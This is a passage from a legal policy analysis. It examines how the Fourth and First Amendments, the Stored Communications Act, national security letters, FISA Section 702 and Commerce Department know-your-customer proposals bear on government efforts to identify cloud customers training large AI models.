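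A standing reporting rule specifies in advance who must report what, unlike an inspection. The banks could challenge their rule in court before filing anything, whereas a Los Angeles hotel owner had to respond to the officer on the spot. Shultz is therefore the closer precedent for a narrow reporting rule. But the judge who suspended New York's home-sharing ordinance relied on Patel, even though the ordinance required monthly reports rather than surprise inspections. The number of people covered evidently matters too. A legislature could easily reduce the constitutional risk by letting providers contest their reporting duty before any penalty accrued.

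Subpoenas can also reach some unknown customers. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed the tax authorities to summon a bank to identify whoever had deposited 400 badly deteriorated $100 bills. The authorities did not know the depositor's name, but they could describe a suspicious transaction. An official who has learned of one unexplained cluster is in a similar position if a statute authorises the subpoena.

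### When a provider becomes a government agent

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a provider that searches a customer's files for its own reasons can generally report what it finds without violating the amendment. But if the provider searches on the government's behalf, the amendment applies as though officials had searched the files themselves. In *Chatrie*, Justice Gorsuch treated Google's search of its location database as a government search because the police had compelled Google to do it.

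Courts have no single test for less obvious cases. Lu explains that some appeals courts ask whether the government knew of and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own ends. Others also ask whether the government compelled the search. Most of these cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images when they find them, but doesn't require them to look. An appeals court held in 2020 that Google was not a government agent when it chose to scan its users' files. Another court accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had an independent business purpose.

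On this basis, Lu thinks providers could have complied with Commerce's January 2024 proposal without becoming government agents, because they would have had to report only training runs they knew about. A duty to inspect training data would be more likely to make them government agents, because they do not appear to inspect it now and could hardly claim that they started for reasons unrelated to the law. Their existing bans on harmful use would be weak evidence of an independent motive if they had never enforced those bans by inspecting training data. A law that punished providers for failing to notice what they should have noticed would fall between these two cases, because it would give them a strong reason to search without requiring it.

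A private company's search can count as a government search even if the government only encourages it. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required some drug and alcohol tests of railway workers and authorised others. It treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to them and made plain that it wanted to share the results. A cloud provider's searches could therefore still count as government searches even if AI reporting were voluntary. The Court nonetheless upheld the tests without warrants, because their purpose was railway safety and not ordinary law enforcement. The government could make a similar argument about AI reporting, but it would be weaker if the information went straight to prosecutors.

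When officials follow up a private search without a warrant, they may not go beyond what the private party has already discovered. Lu reports that appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open files that software has flagged but no employee has opened. Two have required one, and two have not. If a cloud provider's software flagged a job as a possible training run because of its power use, the provider could report the flag, but an official who then opened the customer's files would learn much more than the provider had.

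### Foreign customers and Americans

Foreigners abroad generally cannot rely on the Fourth Amendment. In United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez (1990), American agents had searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect him, because it covers people who belong to the national community or have a sufficient connection with it. His being in custody in California did not establish that connection, because he had not come voluntarily.

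The Singapore company renting a thousand chips would have a slightly better argument for Fourth Amendment protection if its files were in Virginia, because that case concerned property in another country. But a federal appeals court held in 2016 that a foreigner abroad had no Fourth Amendment protection for emails that the government collected inside the United States, so the company would probably lose unless it had an American office or some other substantial connection to the country. The US provider and any American reseller keep their rights in their business records whoever the customer is, and Americans who correspond with the company also keep their rights.

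A rule aimed at foreigners also reaches Americans, because a provider cannot tell who is foreign without checking everyone. Someone in Ohio renting a server for a website would have to give evidence of being American, and the provider would have a new record to protect. Miller and Shultz make it difficult to challenge such a rule under the Fourth Amendment, at least while the records stay with the provider.

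The First Amendment may help customers more, since it protects anonymous speech and some people rent servers to publish anonymously. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for the names of charities' major donors. The state had collected the names from tens of thousands of charities and seldom used them in investigations. That case was about freedom of association, which a company renting chips to train a model would struggle to invoke. The owner of a small political website might have a stronger claim. A rule that covered only very large customers would avoid this problem almost entirely.

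### Compelled speech

Providers can also object under the First Amendment, which protects a right not to speak. Courts give the government more leeway when it requires a business to disclose facts about its trade. Under Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the government can require a disclosure that is purely factual, uncontroversial and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. Lu concludes that requiring providers to report names, payment details and the timing and size of a training run would pass this test. Requiring a provider's view on whether a model could assist cyberattacks might fail it, because the provider would have to judge the model's purpose and capabilities.

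This conclusion seems right, but Zauderer is an awkward basis for it. Most of the disclosure cases Lu cites concern messages to consumers, such as health warnings on cigarettes and soft-drink advertisements, while a confidential report to an agency conveys no message to a provider's customers. Companies routinely file tax returns and customs declarations, and courts rarely treat these as a free-speech problem. Plain usage reports are therefore probably safer from a free-speech challenge than the comparison with advertising suggests.

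The consumer cases are more useful for borderline figures. In 2024, an appeals court upheld new cigarette warnings, accepting as factual both information supported by facts and conclusions driven by those facts. An estimate of the operations in a training run should also qualify as factual if the provider states the utilisation it assumed. A different appeals court ruled in 2023 against a California cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because no strong scientific consensus supported it. A statement that an untested model could automate cyberattacks looks more like the glyphosate warning.

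NetChoice v. Bonta (2024) is an even closer precedent. A California law required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and to give the assessments to state officials on request. A federal appeals court found that this probably violated the First Amendment, even though the assessments would not be public. The decision supports Lu's distinction between facts and judgements. However, California wanted opinions about whether speech was harmful, and a model's ability to find software flaws is a more technical matter. For decades, banks have also had to decide which transactions look suspicious enough to report. Courts might therefore uphold a duty to make judgements about models, but a duty to count chips would be much easier to defend.

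Lu goes further on encryption, arguing that a law requiring providers to write decryption tools would compel speech. Courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, and a provider's encryption reflects its public commitment to privacy, so building a backdoor would force the provider to contradict that commitment. A backdoor into every account would also be far too broad, because few customers are training dangerous models and those who are could add their own encryption. Lu cites an earlier Lawfare article by Diane Bernabei, James Baker and Cosimo Fabrizio, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (2024), for both the speech and privacy objections to backdoors, and in support of a milder alternative, software built into chips that collects only what is needed to check compliance.

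The speech argument is the weakest part of the case. The best-known ruling that code is speech was later withdrawn. That ruling and a similar one from 2000 concerned academics who wanted to publish encryption code, not companies that objected to writing code. Courts also distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function. Apple raised the speech argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts resolved the question. A 1994 law requires telephone companies to build wiretapping capability into their networks.

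The Fourth Amendment objection is stronger, because the whole purpose of such a tool would be to search customers' content. A warrant for a particular customer's files would resolve most of that objection.

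## National security letters and foreign intelligence orders

To get a warrant, officials usually have to show a judge probable cause of a crime. Congress has given them other ways to demand information about a particular customer in investigations of spies, terrorists and foreign governments. The provider normally has to keep these demands secret.

### National security letters

A national security letter is a demand for records that the FBI issues without going to court. Several statutes authorise these letters, and section 2709 of the SCA covers those sent to communications companies. The FBI director can sign a letter or delegate the task to officials who rank at least as high as a deputy assistant director at headquarters or the special agent in charge of a field office. The signer certifies that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation to protect against international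 terrorism or "clandestine intelligence activities", which roughly means spying. Since 2015 the signer has also had to identify a specific person, company, telephone number or account. The FBI therefore cannot use a letter to ask a provider for records on every customer who rented more than 10,000 chips.

Lawyers have long disagreed about which records the FBI can demand with a letter, because two parts of section 2709 do not match. The first part requires companies to hand over "electronic communication transactional records" as well as subscriber and telephone billing information. The next part, on what the FBI may request, lists only the customer's name, address, length of service and "toll billing records", meaning records of telephone calls. In 2008 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded that the shorter list is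 complete, so an internet company has to supply only the equivalent of what a telephone company would. Some companies then refused to hand over anything more. Later, as FBI director, James Comey called the mismatch essentially a typo, and in 2016 a Senate amendment to fix it won 58 of the 60 votes it needed.

It is also unclear whether section 2709 covers cloud computing at all. It binds a "wire or electronic communication service provider" and does not mention remote computing services, the SCA category that best describes renting out chips. Congress named both categories in sections 2702 and 2703, so the omission looks deliberate. The FBI could argue that most large clouds are covered because they also run email, messaging or networking services. But courts tend to classify a company by the service at issue, and a company that only rents out chips seems to have a stronger case than the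 FBI.

If a national security letter can be used on an AI cloud provider, the FBI gets the customer's name, address and length of service. A log of when the customer connected might count as the equivalent of a phone bill. Chip-hours probably would not, even though they appear on the customer's bill, because they measure computing rather than communication. The letter also may not cover card or bank account numbers, which the government can get with an ordinary subpoena under the SCA. The FBI can send the customer's bank a different kind of national security letter, under a financial privacy statute, but it has to know which bank the customer uses.

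The official who signs a letter can forbid the provider to reveal it by certifying that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The provider can still tell its lawyer and the staff it needs to comply, but not the customer, who cannot challenge a letter they don't know about. The provider can ask a federal district court to cancel a letter that is unreasonable, oppressive or unlawful. If the provider objects only to the secrecy, the government has 30 days to ask the court to order that the letter stay secret. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and the phone company CREDO Mobile challenged the secrecy rules on free-speech grounds, and a federal appeals court upheld the rules in 2017.

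### What remains of the business-records power

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's applications in secret and usually with no opposing party. Between 2001 and 2020, section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask this court to order any business to produce "any tangible things" relevant to certain national security investigations. These things would easily have included a cloud provider's usage data.

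Congress let that power expire on 15 March 2020, and FISA reverted to its older text. The FBI can now seek records from only four kinds of business: carriers that transport people or goods, hotels and similar lodgings, storage facilities, and vehicle rental companies. It must also give specific facts for believing that the records concern a foreign power or an agent of one. The statute defines a storage facility as a place for "goods or materials", a definition that fits a cloud provider poorly. The FBI can still use the broader version for investigations or offences that began before the lapse, but few of those will involve a current AI customer.

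FISA's pen-register power is more useful here. It lets the government record addressing information as messages travel, and the same order can require the customer's name, address, periods of use and payment details. The government must certify relevance but doesn't have to show probable cause. Like a national security letter, though, the order applies to communications services, so a company that only rents out chips could dispute it. Neither power lapsed with Section 702 in June 2026 (Homeland Security News Wire, *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday*, 2026).

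### How Section 702 works

For ordinary FISA surveillance, the government needs a separate court order for each target and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government collect communications without individual court orders if the target is a non-American whom officials reasonably believe to be abroad.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the process starts when the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification setting out how agencies will choose targets, limit what they keep about Americans and search what they collect. The court can order changes or approve the certification for up to a year, but it does not approve individual targets.

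Once the court has approved the certification, the government can send a directive to an "electronic communication service provider". The provider must supply any information, facilities or assistance the collection requires, and the government compensates it. Agencies themselves then choose the targets, usually by email address or telephone number. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

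A provider can contest a directive before the surveillance court. If it refuses to comply instead, the government can ask the court to compel it, and the court can hold the provider in contempt if it disobeys the order. WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) puts the possible fine at $250,000 a day.

The government can obtain much more under Section 702 than with a national security letter. Apple's published list of what a FISA order may require includes photos, emails and device backups stored in its cloud, along with subscriber information and connection records. The government could obtain an AI customer's stored code on the same basis, and model weights too, though someone might object that weights are not communications.

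### The 2024 expansion and the data-centre dispute

Section 702 has always covered public clouds because its definition of a provider includes remote computing services. The 2024 debate was about companies that house or handle equipment but don't offer such services to the public.

In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that an unnamed company did not meet the definition and so did not have to comply with a directive. The surveillance appeals court agreed in 2023 and said that Congress could close any gap. The published opinions conceal what the company does, but The New York Times reported in April 2024 that the dispute concerned a data centre for cloud computing.

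Congress responded that month in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the Act extended the definition to any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. It exempted homes, restaurants, community facilities, and hotels and other public accommodation. Congress also added "custodian" to the officers, employees and agents already covered, so the government could apparently approach someone who only looks after the machines.

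Critics objected that the new wording would still cover office landlords, repair firms and many other businesses with access to a router. Senator Ron Wyden called it a dramatic and terrifying expansion of surveillance. The Justice Department promised Congress in a letter that it would apply the new definition only to the type of provider in the court case, and would report to Congress every six months on its use. This promise is weaker than a statutory limit because a later administration can abandon it, and the public can't check whether the government has kept it while the type of provider remains secret.

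For AI computing, the change matters mostly at the edges of the market. Many of the businesses it added are ones that the SCA probably does not cover:

| Business | Does the SCA restrict what it volunteers? | Section 702 before 2024 | Section 702 since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| Data centre leased whole to one developer | Probably not | Doubtful | Probably covered |
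| Landlord supplying space, power and cooling | Probably not | Probably not covered | Covered on the wording, if it has access to the tenant's machines |

A landlord of this kind may have little to give the government beyond the tenant's name, its power bill and physical access to the building. Physical access could be valuable to an intelligence agency, which may be why the government fought over the definition.

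Attempts to narrow the wording have failed so far. Senator Mark Warner, who steered the 2024 Act through the Senate as chair of its Intelligence Committee, promised to revise it. His committee approved narrower language later that year, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill. A 2026 Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow the definition and require warrants for searches of Americans' data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

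### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 Act renewed Section 702 for two years. Congress passed short extensions in the spring of 2026 while members argued over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected material for information about Americans. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a renewal until 2029, but on 5 June a Senate motion to take it up failed by 47 votes to 52. President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting intelligence director, and Democrats refused to support an extension until he withdrew the choice. A temporary extension then failed in the House by 198 votes to 218, as AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports, and Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

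Collection continued anyway because the surveillance court had approved a one-year certification in March, and a transition rule keeps any existing "order, authorization, or directive" in force until it expires. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on the programme, calculates that the certification will expire on 17 March 2027.

Before the lapse, some telephone carriers said they might stop taking part because of their potential legal liability, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). A provider that handed over customers' messages without a valid directive could face lawsuits under the SCA. Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, predicted "high-stakes litigation" and perhaps a temporary halt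 to collection.

The carriers' fear seems exaggerated. The Congressional Research Service notes that the transition rule also preserves providers' immunity for complying with a directive. In 2008, the surveillance court held that a directive issued under the temporary law that preceded Section 702 remained binding after that law expired, and that the court could still enforce it. The Brennan Center, which has no interest in making the programme look secure, argues that a company that stopped complying would be "flouting settled law". According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a prompt renewal so that companies would not begin refusing to comply.

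A cloud provider that had received no directive before 12 June might have a better case for refusing one now. The 2008 decision does not settle the question, because it concerned a directive that already existed when the law expired. However, the transition rule preserves the authorisation behind the March certification, which suggests that the government can still issue new directives under it.

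Congress had not restored Section 702 by 4 December 2026. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Warner and Jim Himes, the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want a renewal before the newly elected Congress takes office. Himes has warned that the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. In a letter, 27 groups opposed attaching a renewal to the annual defence bill (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026), which Senator Mike Rounds has described doing (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). On 18 November negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal. By early December congressional leaders were discussing whether to fold the defence bill into a stopgap funding measure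 due by 11 December (Bloomberg, *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits*).

If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual FISA order for each target once the March certification expires. Senators Cotton and Grassley asked the administration in June to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order could direct what agencies collect abroad by their own means, but it probably could not make an American cloud provider hand over files that the SCA protects, for the same reason Salgado and Litt gave about Commerce's reporting proposal.

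### Using these powers on AI customers

Suppose intelligence officials already suspect that the Shenzhen parent of the Singapore company with a thousand chips works for the Chinese military. They could use Section 702 to target the parent's managers' email accounts at American providers and read their messages to the reseller. They could also try to obtain the files on the rented machines, unless encryption kept the provider from reading them. The files could show what the chips were computing, which billing data would not. Such collection is far more intrusive than a usage report, since it could expose the company's code and its staff's private messages.

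FISA generally treats a company incorporated in the United States as a U.S. person, whoever owns it. If the Shenzhen parent rented its chips through a Delaware subsidiary, agencies could not target the subsidiary under Section 702, even if they knew who owned it, unless a foreign government openly controlled it. They could target the parent's managers in Shenzhen, but not as a pretext for watching someone in the United States.

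The government may lawfully target even a foreign company abroad only if it is seeking foreign intelligence information. FISA's definition of that information covers attacks, sabotage, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, spying and, since 2024, the international drug trade. It also covers, more broadly, information about a foreign power or foreign territory that relates to US national defence, security or foreign affairs. Information about a military laboratory's training run would easily fit this broader category. Information about a shopping company training a customer-service model in Singapore would be much harder to fit, even if the company had used enough computing power to cross a reporting threshold.

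The definition could probably cover much of what falls between those two examples, because officials could argue that any leading Chinese model affects American security. The certification could be narrower than the statute, but the public cannot tell. The government had not published the March court order by early December. Baratta reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (2026) that by late September the government was almost two weeks past the legal deadline for declassifying a surveillance court opinion.

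If Section 702 ends, the government will find it even harder to get information about commercial customers. To obtain an individual FISA order, it would have to show probable cause that the customer was a foreign power or an agent of one. A company that a foreign government directs and controls can qualify, but an ordinary private developer would not, regardless of how many chips it rents.

These powers are best suited to investigating foreign cyberattacks. An investigator who has traced an attack often has an email address or an account to start from. AP reports that officials say Section 702 has given them valuable insight into ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure. National security letters are less useful against ordinary criminal hackers, because the investigation has to concern terrorism or spying. Export-control officials could benefit from intelligence about a Chinese buyer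 they already suspect.

Section 702 is poorly suited to finding unknown AI customers because agencies need an identifier, such as an email address or telephone number, before they can collect anything under it. They therefore cannot use it to search a cloud provider's accounts for large clusters. The 2024 Act also permanently barred them from using Section 702 to collect messages that merely mention a target, so they cannot scan other people's traffic for references to a suspect company.

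Foreign intelligence orders can sometimes help an agency identify an unknown customer through a known one. For example, an agency already reading Shenzhen University's messages might have learned that it was buying access to restricted chips through Yunda Technology. The agency can then trace a chain of intermediaries starting from the final customer, whom the cloud provider cannot see, but only if it is already watching the right organisation.

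## Identity checks and standing reports on foreign customers

A government can learn about customers nobody suspects yet by requiring cloud providers to check their customers' identities and to report some customers without waiting for a demand. Proposals to do this usually combine three duties, which intrude on privacy in different ways.

Requiring providers to verify customers and keep records affects the most people. The provider holds the information until an official demands it or someone steals it, so the risk grows with the number of customers and the time the provider keeps their records. Requiring automatic reports usually affects far fewer customers, but an agency receives their details without any reason to suspect them individually. Requiring providers to cut customers off involves little new disclosure if the government supplies the names. It can still harm a customer more than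 disclosure would, because a company may lose access to the computers its business runs on, possibly by mistake.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

The Commerce proposal of January 2024 contained all three duties. President Trump had ordered the identity checks in Executive Order 13984 of 19 January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers for attacks and moving to new ones before investigators caught up. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added the reports on AI training and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers.

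The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required every American company offering IaaS to have a written programme for identifying its customers, even if it offered only free trials. The explanatory notes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) estimate that the rule would have affected between 25 and 1,837 companies. The upper figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which do not sell cloud computing. Foreign subsidiaries of American providers would not have counted as providers, though one that resold its parent's computing might have counted as a foreign reseller.

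Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have collected the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, and the locations from which it would use the service. A company would also have named its country of incorporation and its beneficial owners. After that, the provider would have logged the IP address, date and time of each visit to the account. Commerce left out national identity numbers because public comments had convinced it that checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

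The provider could verify these details from documents, by other means or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. For cases where it could not form that belief, its programme had to set out when it would refuse the customer, restrict the account or close it.

The provider would also have had to check anyone who claimed to be a US person. The proposal treated anyone located in the United States as a US person, so a Chinese student in Ohio would have qualified. A Delaware company would have been exempt from the requirements only if all its beneficial owners were US persons, which is a stricter test than FISA's definition.

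The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who exercised substantial control over the customer or held at least 25% of it. This definition fits export controls awkwardly because it covers people and not parent companies. For the Singapore company renting a thousand chips, the provider would have had to identify the people behind the Shenzhen parent rather than the parent itself. If five shareholders each owned a fifth of the parent, none would have reached 25%, and the record might have held only the name and address of a chief executive. That address would probably have been in Shenzhen, but the proposal did not directly require providers to record where the ultimate parent had its headquarters, which is what matters under the export rule of November 2026.

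The provider would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. For a customer who stayed ten years, that meant holding some details for at least twelve. Commerce wanted investigators to have time to request the records if an account turned out to be hosting attacks. The provider would also have had to protect the records, for example with encryption, and keep them from employees who did not need them.

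Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers run the same checks, and to drop within 30 days any reseller they knew had not fixed its failings. Yunda Technology, for example, would have had to identify Shenzhen University before selling it access to Amazon's servers. But Yunda would have kept the record of that check, probably beyond the reach of an American subpoena. Amazon would have collected Yunda's written procedures but not its customer list.

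Every year, the provider would have certified to Commerce that its programme complied with the rule. Most of the certificate would have covered the provider itself, including its verification tools, number of customers and foreign resellers. But the provider would also have had to describe the accounts of foreign customers it had failed to verify, including when it had set up each account, when it would close it, and "any other information available" about the nature of the account. The provider could therefore have disclosed customer records to an agency through a routine compliance form, and the SCA generally forbids such disclosure without legal process.

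### Reports on foreign training runs

The 15-day report would have covered foreign customers whose dealings with a provider could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. Besides identifying the customer, the provider would have reported the training run's estimated number of operations, start and finish dates, and chip model. It would also have described how the customer protected its model weights, and any security breach in the past four years that had exposed them. Commerce could then have asked for more information, which the provider would have had 15 days to supply.

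Voci (2024), commenting for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, objected that providers have no direct access to customers' training and cybersecurity practices. He seems right. A provider would have had to ask the customer and pass on the answers, while certifying to the Commerce Department that the whole report was true.

The proposal also contained no numerical threshold. Commerce planned to publish technical conditions later, and Order 14110 set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations on a very large cluster. CDT pointed out that the proposed definition of harmful capabilities included generating misinformation, so it could cover almost any generative model. The technical conditions might have excluded most of those models, but commenters could not yet know whether they would.

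Commerce gave examples of who would have to report. An American company that invests in a foreign developer partly through cloud credits would have to report if it had reason to believe the developer would use the credits to train such a model. If an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's data center, the company training the model would have to report the run, and the data center's owner would not.

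Deliberately avoiding the facts would not have excused a provider from reporting, because "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer from such avoidance. The annual certificate also had to describe the tools the provider used to detect relevant training runs. These provisions weaken Lu's argument that providers could have complied without becoming government agents. The proposal did not order providers to inspect customers' files, but a provider with no means of detection would have had trouble completing the certificate.

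### Bans, exemptions and penalties

The proposal would also have let the commerce secretary forbid or restrict accounts for a foreign person, or for foreigners in a particular country, after finding reasonable grounds to link them to cyberattacks through American clouds. Each measure could have lasted a year, with extensions. Providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, which is far too long to stop a particular attack. Voci cites CrowdStrike, a security company, which found that intruders in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to spread beyond the first machine they broke into. A ban might have been more useful against a reseller that kept supplying attackers.

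A provider could have avoided the identity checks by persuading the secretary that it had a good programme for preventing abuse. Under that programme, the provider would have had to look for warning signs, such as suspicious identity papers or unusual account activity, and respond to them. In deciding whether to grant the exemption, the secretary would have considered whether the provider voluntarily gave investigators forensic information and shared data through an industry consortium. The exemption would not have covered the training reports, and the secretary could have withdrawn it at any time.

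Under this exemption, customers might have handed over fewer documents, but the provider would have watched their behaviour more closely. The exemption also raises the problem from Skinner, the railway drug-testing case, because a provider that helps investigators to keep the exemption is not clearly acting voluntarily.

A provider could have broken the rule even if no attack occurred, for example by failing to maintain its identification programme or by continuing to deal with a reseller that had none. The maximum criminal fine for wilful violations was $1 million, on top of the civil fines and prison terms that BSA listed.

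### What remains of the proposal

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 but left his own Order 13984 in place. The White House (2025) extended the national emergency underlying Order 13984 that March, and a June order in the Federal Register (2025) mentioned Order 13984 without revoking it. In March 2026 Trump extended the emergency for another year, again listing Order 13984 among the measures taken under it, as congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) shows.

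A presidential order therefore still supports the identity checks and account bans, but not the training reports. The duties concerning foreign resellers have also lost their clearest basis, although Order 13984 might support a version of them because it covers people who sub-lease cloud services. Commerce does not appear to have finalised or withdrawn the proposal. A president could try to revive the training reports with a new order, but it would face the same conflict with the SCA.

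### Checking only the largest customers

Egan and Heim proposed a much narrower scheme in 2023. The provider first looks at how much computing a customer wants, then applies the full checks only to customers approaching a threshold of total operations. They suggested setting the threshold at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

The provider would need only the measurements in its billing data. Customers who want thousands of chips usually have to ask in advance and negotiate with the provider's sales staff. Their orders also show how the chips are connected, which can help distinguish training from other work. For customers whose use grows gradually, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

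They expected this to affect only a few customers at a few providers. They also expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing power than a leading developer or about as much.

The few customers above the threshold would face deeper checks than Commerce proposed. The suggested checks cover directors and board members, the purpose of the computing, and the beneficial owners' home addresses, dates of birth, nationalities and government identity numbers. Egan and Heim write that their approach needs no privacy trade-off because the provider already has the usage data. Providers do have data on chip-hours, but they probably don't already have personal details such as an owner's passport number.

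Providers would report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include being on a US trade blacklist, having unexplained funding, and requesting much more computing than today's leading models needed. Another is having a director who works with a research institution in a country of concern, so a company might be reported because one of its directors holds a visiting post at a Chinese university. The reports would raise the same SCA problem as Commerce's, and the executive order that Egan and Heim recommend could not solve it.

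A fixed threshold would soon cover too many companies. Egan and Heim cite estimates that the computing used to train leading models was doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace, the largest training runs would be 8 to 64 times bigger after three years, and a threshold left at GPT-4's level would include many developers far from the frontier. Failed experiments and earlier versions also count towards the total, which can reach two to four times what the final training run needs. Egan and Heim therefore wanted the government to review the threshold regularly.

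They also suggested that Commerce could combine light checks on all cloud customers, under Order 13984, with thorough checks on those above the threshold. This would help investigators trace cyberattacks, but it would lose the narrower scheme's main privacy advantage.

### Asking the developer or the cluster's owner

A government can avoid the SCA problem by asking the developer directly. The developer also has information its cloud provider cannot see, such as safety test results.

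Order 14110 took this approach under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industries important to national defence. Developers had to report their plans for training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. They also had to report who held the model weights, how they protected them, and the results of their tests for dangerous behaviour. In January 2024, the Biden White House announced that Commerce had used the act to compel developers to report.

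Anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. Reaching that threshold takes roughly 100,000 H100 chips at a commonly quoted speed, or a hundred times what the Singapore company rents. The owner did not have to name its customers, so even a large public cloud provider could file this report without disclosing customer records.

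In September 2024, BIS proposed making these reports quarterly. Companies would have had to tell the bureau about any such training run or cluster they had, or planned to have within six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. The rule would have applied to US persons, while the January proposal dealt with foreign customers, so Commerce would have received information directly from American developers and learned about foreign ones from their cloud providers. BIS had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Order 14110. A later president could order similar reports as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force.

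Direct reporting depends on honesty, and American officials have little power over a foreign developer that stays silent. But reports of clusters and reports of training runs can partly check each other. If an owner reports a very large cluster and nobody reports a training run that could be using it, officials at least know whom to question first.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have put duties on developers and on operators of computing clusters about as large as those in Order 14110. The operators' duties would have applied when a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, generally one that needed more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. The operator would have recorded the customer's identity, payment details, business purpose and the IP addresses used to log in, and assessed whether the customer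 intended to train such a model. It would have kept records of these checks for seven years and given them to the state attorney general on request. It would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly.

SB 1047 would have required providers to verify customers and be able to cut them off, but not to report on them automatically. The rules covered customers of every nationality, so providers would not have needed to determine which customers were American. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. His veto message did not criticise the customer checks.

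In 2025, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which places no duties on cluster operators. Since January 2026, developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations have had to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and the largest must also send it summaries of some of their risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The European Union's AI Act is more useful for learning about training runs because it requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of knowing that they will.

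None of these three laws requires cloud providers to identify their customers. However, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the November 2026 export rule lets US-headquartered hardware owners receive advanced chips in five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, without a licence if they report monthly.

The table compares the main proposals.

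| Design | Customers or companies affected | What the government receives without a demand |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's identity checks | All customers answer questions, and foreign ones give full details | A yearly certificate, with details of unverified accounts |
| Commerce's training reports | Foreign customers training large models, probably very few at 10²⁶ operations | Identity, payment and log-in details, and facts about the training run |
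| Egan and Heim's scheme | Customers near the threshold, a handful in 2023 | Reports on customers that match a high-risk profile |
| BIS's September 2024 proposal | At most 15 US companies, on BIS's estimate | Training plans, security measures, test results and cluster locations |
| SB 1047's customer checks | Customers of any nationality renting enough to train a covered model | Nothing about customers |

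### Objections and possible changes

The strongest privacy objections concern the identity checks Commerce proposed. CDT argued that few documents prove someone is an American citizen or permanent resident, so providers would ask for passports, green cards or birth certificates. It said many would then keep copies to show an auditor, which could endanger customers who are journalists or dissidents. CDT overstated the need for these documents, because customers in the United States did not count as foreign under Commerce's definition. But the proposal did not list acceptable evidence, and a provider facing heavy penalties might well have asked for a passport anyway.

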